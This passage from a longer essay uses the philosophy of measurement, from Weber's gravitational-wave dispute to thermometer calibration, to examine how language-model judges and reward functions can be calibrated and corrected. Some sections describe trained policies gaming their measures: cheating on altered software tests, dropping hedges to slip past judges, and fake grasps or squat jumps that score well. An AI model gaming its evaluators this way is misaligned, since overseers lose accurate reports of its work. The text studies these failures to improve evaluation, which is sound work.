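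Most experiments avoid this regress because people can recognise success. Collins also studied a physicist who had great trouble building a type of laser, but everyone could tell whether one worked, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Weber's field had no such test. Collins found physicists judging experiments by the prestige of the university, the personality of the experimenter and even nationality, and inferred that no set of scientific criteria could settle the question. Feiten points out that this inference is weak, since people can use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

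The dispute ended around 1975 for almost everyone except Weber and his supporters. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, attributes this to strongly worded publications about ambiguous results. Richard Garwin was the first to state flatly in print that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same.

### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, thinks that the critics won because they had better evidence. *Experiment in Physics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Franklin co-wrote, reports that the critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber said that his method of analysis was better suited to the signal, so the critics tried it on their own data and still found nothing. They also sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses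 with his method.

Weber's work had other problems. A programming error had created false matches between his detectors, and he once reported matches between two records that were actually made four hours apart.

Testing an instrument by having it detect a known signal is a form of calibration. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that this need not be circular, because the known signal is not the one the experiment is looking for, and experimenters can produce it with procedures they established earlier. In 1989, Franklin and his colleagues gave the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as they get hotter. The thermometer itself works by expansion, but we can avoid circularity by calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which measures pressure and does not presuppose that objects expand when heated.

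Collins (1985) replies in *Changing Order* that calibration assumes the substitute signal mimics a gravitational wave, which one could always dispute. The critics applied an electrostatic pulse to one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on the whole bar at once. One physicist raised this objection at the time and tried to calibrate his own bar with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. Weber could have objected to that too, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave. By accepting the pulses as a fair test, Weber gave up an argument that could have prolonged the dispute. Collins therefore thinks that calibration mattered because it limited how people could interpret the results, and that these limits broke the circle.

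The two positions are closer than they sound. Collins denies having said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, grants that the case was not at all typical, because in most experiments the known signal is clearly an adequate substitute. In a joint chapter in 2016, Franklin and Collins agreed that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, but they still disagreed about historical method and what the people involved had intended.

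Franklin argues more convincingly that physicists were right to reject Weber's results. The matches between records made four hours apart are especially damaging, because they cast doubt on Weber's analysis whatever gravitational waves turn out to be like. But Collins is right that detecting a pulse shows only that a bar responds to pulses. The critics needed separate evidence that it would also respond to gravitational waves, and they had some, since they had also searched for the longer signals that Weber suggested.

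### What carries over to judges of AI behaviour

The circle carries over when people have no agreed examples of success. A good judge of sportsmanship is one that prefers agents that drive fairly, but one way to find out which agents drive fairly is to ask a good judge. If a model and a person disagree about a race, either could be wrong. The circle is less of a problem when success is as easy to see as vaporised concrete. For example, people can see that a humanoid has fallen over without a theory of running.

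Model judges can be calibrated too. Guerra and colleagues gave them answers already known to be right or wrong, which served the same purpose as the pulses Weber's critics used. The altered software tests in *ImpossibleBench* could supply another known signal, because any program that passes them must have cheated. Researchers could show a judge the programs that passed and count how many it approved.

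Collins's objection then applies as well, because the planted cheats may not resemble the ones the judge has to detect in use. This matters more in AI training than it did for Weber, because a policy, unlike a gravitational wave, changes to suit whatever is measuring it, as happened in the long training runs of Rentschler and Roberts. Known cheats therefore have to be planted throughout training.

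Weber's dispute also has a parallel in the search for rewards. A physicist told Collins that Weber would combine his data in twelve different ways and try twenty thresholds on each until a peak appeared. The story is second-hand, and the numbers are probably not exact. But twelve times twenty is 240 analyses, and by chance alone a result three standard deviations from the average turns up 0.27% of the time. If the analyses were independent, the chance of finding at least one such result in pure noise would be

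1 − 0.9973²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.48

Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chance would be lower. The same risk arises when Eureka picks the best of 400 rewards by F.

### When one model judges another

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that using a language model to judge a language model's output is inherently circular. They claim that this check cannot justify the output, however good the judge becomes, because even an ideal model "produces propositions, not observations".

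Romanchuk and Bondar consider software agents that call on tools. Suppose an agent planning a task calls a tool to assess the risk, and the tool, which is another language model, returns "High risk". Many systems would record this output in the same way as a sensor reading, even though nobody has observed anything. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, in which a claim with little support gains authority by passing through a trusted channel.

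Their main result, the theorem of inevitable self-licensing, makes three assumptions:

1. The system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable claims of a single type.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, regardless of how the tool works.
3. It decides whether to assert a claim, qualify it or refuse to make it, and claims written by language models can influence that decision.

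In Romanchuk and Bondar's proof, one model makes a claim, p₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns p₂. The system accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of p₁. Since both claims are of the same type and come from the same kind of process, they conclude that p₁ has helped to justify itself.

They do not claim that every system has this flaw. A designer could avoid it by labelling tools as observers (such as sensors), computations (such as sorting) or generators (such as language models), and by never counting a generator's output as an observation. This seems a good idea, because someone auditing a decision will want to know whether a claim came from a test or was generated by a model. But a genuine observation can still fail to capture what people wanted, as the distance measured in the kettle task did.

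The proof also has a gap. An argument is circular when a claim is among its own supports. Here the second model evaluates p₁, which does not require assuming that p₁ is true. When one accountant checks another's sums, both produce the same type of claim by the same kind of process, but the check is not circular, because otherwise no one could check another person's work.

A judge may also have its own observations. The model judge in the *Gran Turismo* system, for example, received the recorded data from each race. Romanchuk and Bondar define an inference as adding support when it introduces new observations. They could reply that the judge has no validated rule for reaching a verdict from the data, and they require someone to establish such rules from outside. Testing a judge on labelled cases is an outside check, although it gives an error rate rather than a guarantee.

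### Shared origin and shared error

Two models have a shared origin if they come from the same developer, the same training data or, in the extreme case, the same set of weights. They have a shared error if the judge tends to approve the particular mistakes that the other model makes. Bayes' rule shows why the second matters:

odds that an answer is right, once accepted = odds before × P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

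Take a model that answers correctly 70% of the time and a judge that accepts 90% of its correct answers. What the judge's approval is worth then depends on how many of the wrong answers it accepts:

| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 2% | 99% |

In the first row, the judge accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, so its approval is not evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, its approval is strong evidence, even if the judge is a copy of the model it judges. The judge's origin does not appear in the formula and matters only because models with the same training are more likely to have the same blind spots.

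The experiments by Rentschler and Roberts illustrate both halves of the distinction. A small model that judged its own solutions still improved a great deal at first, so a shared origin did not make the judge useless. A panel of four models from different developers did not prevent the later collapse, so using different developers did not protect against a shared error. The four may have learned from overlapping data, in which case their origins may not have been completely separate.

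Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem uses only the fact that both outputs are claims of one type, not that they share an origin or an error. That is too little to show that a judge's approval is worthless. To show that, they would need evidence of shared error that persists as judges improve. They give no data on this and present the result as needing none. Without persistent shared error, a better judge moves down the table and its approval becomes stronger evidence.

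A narrower version of their claim holds. Someone has to know which answers were wrong to tell which row of the table a judge belongs in, and no one can tell from a judge's own verdicts, even a human judge's, which approvals were mistakes. A second judge helps only when the two disagree. The labels have to come from another source, such as an answer key or a panel of experts, and someone then has to decide how far to trust that source.

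## Calibration, agreement between measures and gradual correction

The regress argument assumes that a measure deserves trust only after someone has checked it, and that an untrustworthy measure can't make another one trustworthy. Philosophers have found reasons to doubt both assumptions, and each of their replies has a counterpart in reward design.

### Starting from clear cases

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the general form of the difficulty the problem of the criterion. We need a good procedure to separate true appearances from false ones, but we cannot know that the procedure is good unless we already know which appearances are true. According to Elgin's *Iterative Explication*, Chisholm concluded that we can deal with the problem "only by begging the question". He preferred to begin with particular judgements and require general procedures to fit them.

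Nobody needs a definition of running to know that a humanoid robot lying on the floor is not running. If a metric gives that robot a high score, the metric is wrong. On this view, a few judgements need no earlier check, so the chain of checks can stop at them.

A judge might get such cases right for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to the right differences when deciding if a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They took sentences that the evidence supported and made one small edit to each. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". A third group changed only the format, the register or the order of the clauses.

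Each judge then gets two scores:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A good judge needs both S and R to be close to 1. A thermometer stuck at one reading has S = 1 and R = 0, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measures only stability.

One model wrote the edits and a model from another family screened them. Three human annotators then decided which edits were meaningful by labelling 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence was the original. Any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time. The models used as judges came from a third set of families, so no model judged its own edits.

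The seven judges left their verdicts alone after 94.5% of the harmless edits, on average, but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones:

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a general property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
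| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | 2.9–8.4% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of the meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9.3%. These are mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. Each judge's cut-off was chosen so that at least 90% of harmless edits did not change the verdict. A looser cut-off would catch more real changes but raise more false alarms. Even so, a model trained against one of these judges could drop its hedges and usually go undetected.

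A similar test for a racing judge would use one pair of recordings that differ only in one deliberate collision, and another pair that differ only in the colour of the cars.

Chen and colleagues expected that adding a short explanation after a name would be a clear case of a harmless edit, but their annotators disagreed. One thought it changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, and the other two thought so in only 3. The researchers dropped that kind of edit. They also dropped padding, because the model that wrote it kept using phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim that wasn't in the evidence.

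A set of correct labels can also be a poor test if surface features predict the labels. In RewardBench, a standard set of paired answers for testing reward models, the preferred answer is shorter in 59.7% of pairs. On MT-Bench, where people voted between pairs of answers, a program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation matched 67.4% of the votes. A judge with the same score may therefore be relying on those features rather than on the content of the answers.

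The more serious limit is that the cases everyone agrees on tend to be easy. A judge that can recognise a fallen robot may still misjudge a squat jump, and an optimised policy is more likely to produce a squat jump than a fall.

### Agreement between measures

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter of the 1840s, found a way to test thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that should not matter. His test relied on what Hasok Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong.

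Regnault varied the glass. These are some of his readings, as NYU's notes give them, in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. When Regnault compared two air thermometers filled to different densities, they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

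Regnault's test needed almost no theory, only the principle of single value, whereas De Luc's experiment with mixed water had relied on an assumption about how water takes up heat. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for the air in some thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error in those readings hardly affected the result.

But Regnault showed only that air thermometers pass a test that mercury ones fail, not that air expands evenly. If two types of thermometer had both passed but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them. As Mapping Ignorance points out, he could also have kept varying things forever, so he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

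People can test a judge in the same way, by changing the camera angle or the order of two videos. The judges that rated the same answer differently after seeing other people's opinions failed a test of this kind. Tests of self-consistency can expose a bad measure, but passing them doesn't show that a measure is good. Forward speed passes because a formula gives the same number every time, yet it still counts a squat jump as a run.

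Agreement between different types of instrument is better evidence. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into a voltage. All gave about −40°C. Each instrument could have been wrong, but there is no obvious reason why an error from the way alcohol expands would match an error in a voltage.

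How much agreement is worth depends on whether the errors are separate. Take again the model that is right 70% of the time and the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that its approval raises the chance of a right answer to 91%. Now a second judge with the same error rates accepts the answer too:

| How the judges' mistakes are related | Both accept a right answer | Both accept a wrong answer | Chance the answer is right |
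|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 4% | 98% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 85.5% | 12% | 94% |
| Identical | 90% | 20% | 91% |

In the last row, the second judge adds no information. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere between the first row and the last. We can't tell where from their agreement alone, because agreement is high whether both are right or they share a mistake.

Judges can also share an error because they all see the same faulty material. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes tests of AI agents in which a language model plays the customer. Changing that model shifted the agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points on the retail tasks of a benchmark called τ-bench. Agents that did nothing at all passed 38% of its airline booking tasks. Raters who applied the scoring rule perfectly would all agree that those agents had passed, but Caban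 argues that such agreement only reproduces the distortion in what is being rated.

Caban also proposes that losses of validity multiply along an evaluation. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what matters, the simulated users 80% and the judging 75%, then

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

He says this is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and warns that it may be too optimistic when the same company's models do several of the jobs. It does show why improving the last stage can't make up for a bad choice of tasks.

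### Correcting the standard you started with

In the HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being "completely stuck" on how thermometers and theories of heat each depend on the other. He got past this by noticing that scientists had started with a standard they could not prove, used it to learn something, and then corrected it, without ever waiting for a secure starting point. He named this process epistemic iteration.

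People first judged temperature by touch. They often disagreed about which things were warmer, but they agreed about clear cases such as fire and ice. They then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises as it warms. Such a tube, without numbers, is called a thermoscope, and people trusted it because it matched what they felt in the clear cases.

Then they used the thermoscope on the unclear cases. If the liquid rose, they could count the thing as warm, which gave them more clear cases for testing the next, finer instrument. In time people began to trust the thermoscope over their skin. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives one reading. Someone who shivers while the thermoscope reading stays the same now concludes that they have a fever, not that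 the room has cooled.

Elgin uses this history to answer Chisholm, who treated both the criterion and the particular judgements as fixed. If both can change, an early set of judgements can support a criterion, and that criterion can correct a later set. The same judgements never have to both test the criterion and be tested by it. Elgin compares the result to a spiral rather than a circle.

Programming benchmarks have developed in much this way. OpenAI used a model's repeated failures on SWE-bench Verified to find faults in its tests, and would not have known where to look without the benchmark. FrontierCode then also took into account what maintainers think of a code change.

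In reward design too, people can use instruments to correct their own judgments. A sensor that records when a car leaves the track will detect a shortcut that a viewer missed. At other times the person should correct the instrument's measurement, as when someone objected to the squat jump.

When a measurement contradicts a person's judgment, the choice between them should depend on whether the person would accept the correction after seeing the evidence. Consistency was the reason to trust the thermoscope over skin, but it can't be the rule here, because forward speed is far more consistent than people's opinions of a gait and was still the worse guide to running. Someone who approved of the robot hand's fake grasp would probably change their mind after seeing it from a second camera, while someone who rejected the squat jump would not change theirs after seeing its speed. This rule works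 only while the evidence is not misleading, and it leaves the final decision to people, which is appropriate when the question is what they wanted.

Iteration can also fail. The HPS Podcast's interview with Chang gives alchemy as an example of a starting point that failed, at least as a way to make gold. Elgin adds that an engineering limit or an unclear set of remaining cases could have stopped the development of thermometers at any stage. Iteration also needs a source of corrections. If a model keeps rewriting its metric from the previous version and nobody looks at a robot, it may go through many rounds without correcting anything. LEARN-Opt keeps its metrics fixed, so it can improve the reward but not the standard used to judge it.

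### What has to stay still

Chang thinks measurements can improve without getting closer to the truth, because no one can compare a thermometer's reading with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but argues that successful measurement gives us knowledge of real "fixed points" in the world, even if our theories about them are wrong.

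Isaac calls measurements successful when they converge and are precise. They converge when methods with different assumptions give the same value. One example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value by measuring the electric charge on drops of oil. The jiggling that Perrin used as evidence was only a source of noise for Millikan, so it would be odd for the two methods to be wrong by the same amount.

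Measurements are precise when repeating them gives nearly the same number. Isaac thinks this is harder to fake than a good classification. Astronomers could redefine "planet" when Pluto fit the category poorly, but redefining "boiling" would not bring boiling-point readings of 98 and 101 degrees closer together. To do that, experimenters have to find conditions in which the water behaves the same way each time, and such conditions have to exist. Millikan had Avogadro's number to four significant figures by 1911, and physicists had it to more than nine by 2014.

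So what stays still when the thing we want to measure is human intent?

Some of the ground truth is physical, such as whether a robot fell or a car left the track. These facts do not depend on anyone's opinion, and people seldom change their minds about wanting to avoid those outcomes. Some of the ground truth is shared practice. Pairs of people who judged the *Gran Turismo* agents agreed much more often than chance would predict, so they were probably responding to something in common.

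People's detailed criteria are less stable than the boiling point of water, because people revise them as they look at results. If we ask someone repeatedly about a robot's gait, their answers may never settle, or may settle only because repeated questioning has formed a habit. A more precise instrument would not help in either case.

It is also unclear whether intent is a quantity. Isaac does not count a ranking alone as measurement, because his argument depends on distances between numbers. Preferences begin as rankings, and systems such as Elo and Bradley–Terry turn them into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute in psychology. Joel Michell accuses psychologists of assuming that attributes such as ability are quantities without seriously testing that assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that psychologists' statistical models do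 test it, because the data can fail to fit them.

The same test works for racing agents. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, which are 3 to 1 in each case, and predicts that people will prefer A to C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they choose A only 60% of the time, the agents do not lie on a single scale. Perhaps A overtakes more fairly than B, B blocks more fairly than C, and people weigh the two differently.

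Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think some social concepts are always like this. They call them Ballung concepts, the philosopher Otto Neurath's term for concepts with fuzzy edges that shift with context. Poverty is one of their examples. They argue that a single number cannot represent such a concept without losing part of its meaning, so people need several measures, chosen for the purpose at hand. Sportsmanship seems a good candidate. It may still contain fixed points, such as a strong dislike of deliberate collisions, even if no single score for sportsmanship has a fixed point.

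### Reading a reward as evidence

Evidence from an unverified source can be useful as long as we allow for how often the source is wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues applied this idea to reward functions. They proposed that an AI system should treat the reward function it is given as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

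Let r̃ be the reward that the designer wrote, r the reward that would capture what they want, and M̃ the world they wrote it for. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in that world:

P(r̃ | r, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how much true reward r an agent would earn in M̃ if it optimised r̃. The number β is high if designers are usually good at choosing rewards and low if they are not. For each r, the probabilities of all the rewards the designer might have written add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

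P(r | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r, M̃) × P(r)

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer's maps contain no lava, so the reward doesn't cover it. Later the robot has to cross an area with lava, and if it takes its reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose the designer's map has one route of eight dirt squares and another of four grass squares, and that each dirt square costs 1 point. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. If each grass square really costs 3 points, the dirt route costs 8 and the grass route 12. With β = 1 and only these two routes to choose from, the chance of writing a reward that favours dirt is

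e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.98

If the true penalty for grass were only 1 point, the grass route's total penalty would be 4, and the chance would be about 0.02. The written reward therefore favours the first possibility by about 55 to 1, which is strong evidence that the designer dislikes grass.

It is no evidence about lava, because neither route has any. The robot is left with whatever it believed about lava beforehand. Say it gives a 10% chance that crossing a square of lava costs 100 points and a 90% chance that it costs 1. A shortcut with three dirt squares and one lava square then has an expected cost of

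3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.9

so the robot should take an eight-point detour. Hadfield-Menell's team used a more cautious rule, planning for the worst among a sample of plausible true rewards.

People who write a reward for forward speed are probably picturing bodies that run when they go fast. The system can learn from the reward that they want speed, but very little about whether they would accept a squat jump, so it makes sense for the system to ask when it discovers one.

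Later papers studied what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah and colleagues, had the system choose which rewards the designer should compare, to make each answer as informative as possible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), by Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and combined these rewards by inference. People found this faster and easier than writing one reward for all environments, and the results were better. *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice* (2020), by Hong Jun Jeon, Milli and Dragan, showed that the same kind of formula can cover demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and a decision to switch the robot off. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), by Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Dragan, had the system look for situations that might expose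 a flaw in the reward and show them to the designer before deployment.

The method can represent uncertainty only about features it has variables for. Without a variable for gait, for example, it cannot account for the possibility that gait matters. It also assumes that designers write rewards that work in the environment they are designing for, but many participants in the study by Booth's team failed to do so. Lowering β allows for random mistakes, but participants commonly made the systematic mistake of ranking states by how good they seemed, and a system would need a model of that habit to correct for it.

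The starting beliefs P(r) also need a source. This is less worrying than an unchecked metric because later evidence can change these beliefs, except for possibilities that started with a probability of zero.

### Judging an evaluation by what it predicts

If a score is evidence, it should help us predict results we have not seen yet. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI agents should be judged by this standard. They call it predictive validity and define it as the correlation between rankings on the tasks used for scoring and rankings on new tasks.

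Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, in which agents handled industrial maintenance. Teams could see their position on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later ran a hidden evaluation. The rank correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning tasks, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying them out, across 13 teams. With so few teams, the true correlation for carrying out tasks could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

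Patel and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest holds back some tasks of the same kinds. A harder one holds back a whole type of equipment, so that agents ranked on chillers are then tested on pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. The researchers would accept that they are wrong, and that ordinary leaderboards are good enough, if rankings on old and new tasks correlate at 0.85 or more in at least two of the three tests.

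The equivalent test for a reward search would be to rank policies on flat ground and check whether the ranking holds on a slope. The REvolve car's trouble in heavier traffic involves one policy rather than a ranking, but such a test would reveal that kind of surprise.

Predictive validity describes a benchmark, so it can't by itself show which agent is best. For that, the paper suggests a score equal to an agent's average minus penalties for unstable rankings and uneven results. The researchers have not yet set the weights. They plan to choose weights that predict rankings on the harder tests, so they will need further tests to check whether the score works.

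The hidden evaluation is also a measure. If the public and hidden tests both count a thrown package as a delivery, scores on one will predict scores on the other very well. Prediction gets us closer to intent only if the predicted outcome reflects intent better than the public test does. Whether a warehouse is still using the robot a year later is one such outcome.

### Correcting a judge's score

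A judge with known error rates can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because we can correct for them. Let p be the true share of good outputs. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge passes most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

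Solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of a model's outputs, and that tests on labelled examples have put its sensitivity at 0.95 and its specificity at 0.60. Then

p = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the outputs are really good. But if further training lowers the specificity to 0.40, the same pass rate means something else:

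p = (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

At a specificity of 0.20, a pass rate of 80% would be what we'd expect if none of the outputs were good.

The pass rate can even rise while quality falls. If it went from 80% to 85% as specificity dropped to 0.40, a team still using the old specificity would calculate that the share of good outputs had risen from 73% to 82%, when it had actually fallen to 71%.

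Specificity can drop without any change in the judge. Suppose the judge rejects 60 of 100 bad outputs, a specificity of 0.60. Training discourages the kinds it rejects until only 27 of those are left, but does not discourage the 40 that pass. The judge still catches those kinds of mistakes as well as before, but it now rejects only 27 of 67 bad outputs, a specificity of 0.40.

The correction is only as reliable as the labelled examples. If the original specificity of 0.60 was measured on 100 bad outputs, its margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, which puts the true share of good outputs between 67% and 77%. If the examples were all clear cases, the judge's specificity on ordinary outputs is probably lower than 0.60. Chen and colleagues add that any flaw in the labels carries over into the correction. If the judge could pass the calibration test by counting words, the measured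 error rates will not hold for outputs where length is unrelated to quality.

A judge's error rate therefore applies only to one system at one stage of training. To keep using the correction, a team has to take fresh samples from the current system, including outputs that the judge has passed, and have them labelled by someone who can see more than the judge can. Mixing a few known answers into the training, as Rentschler and Roberts did, helps slow the decline, but the team still has to repeat the calibration as the system changes.
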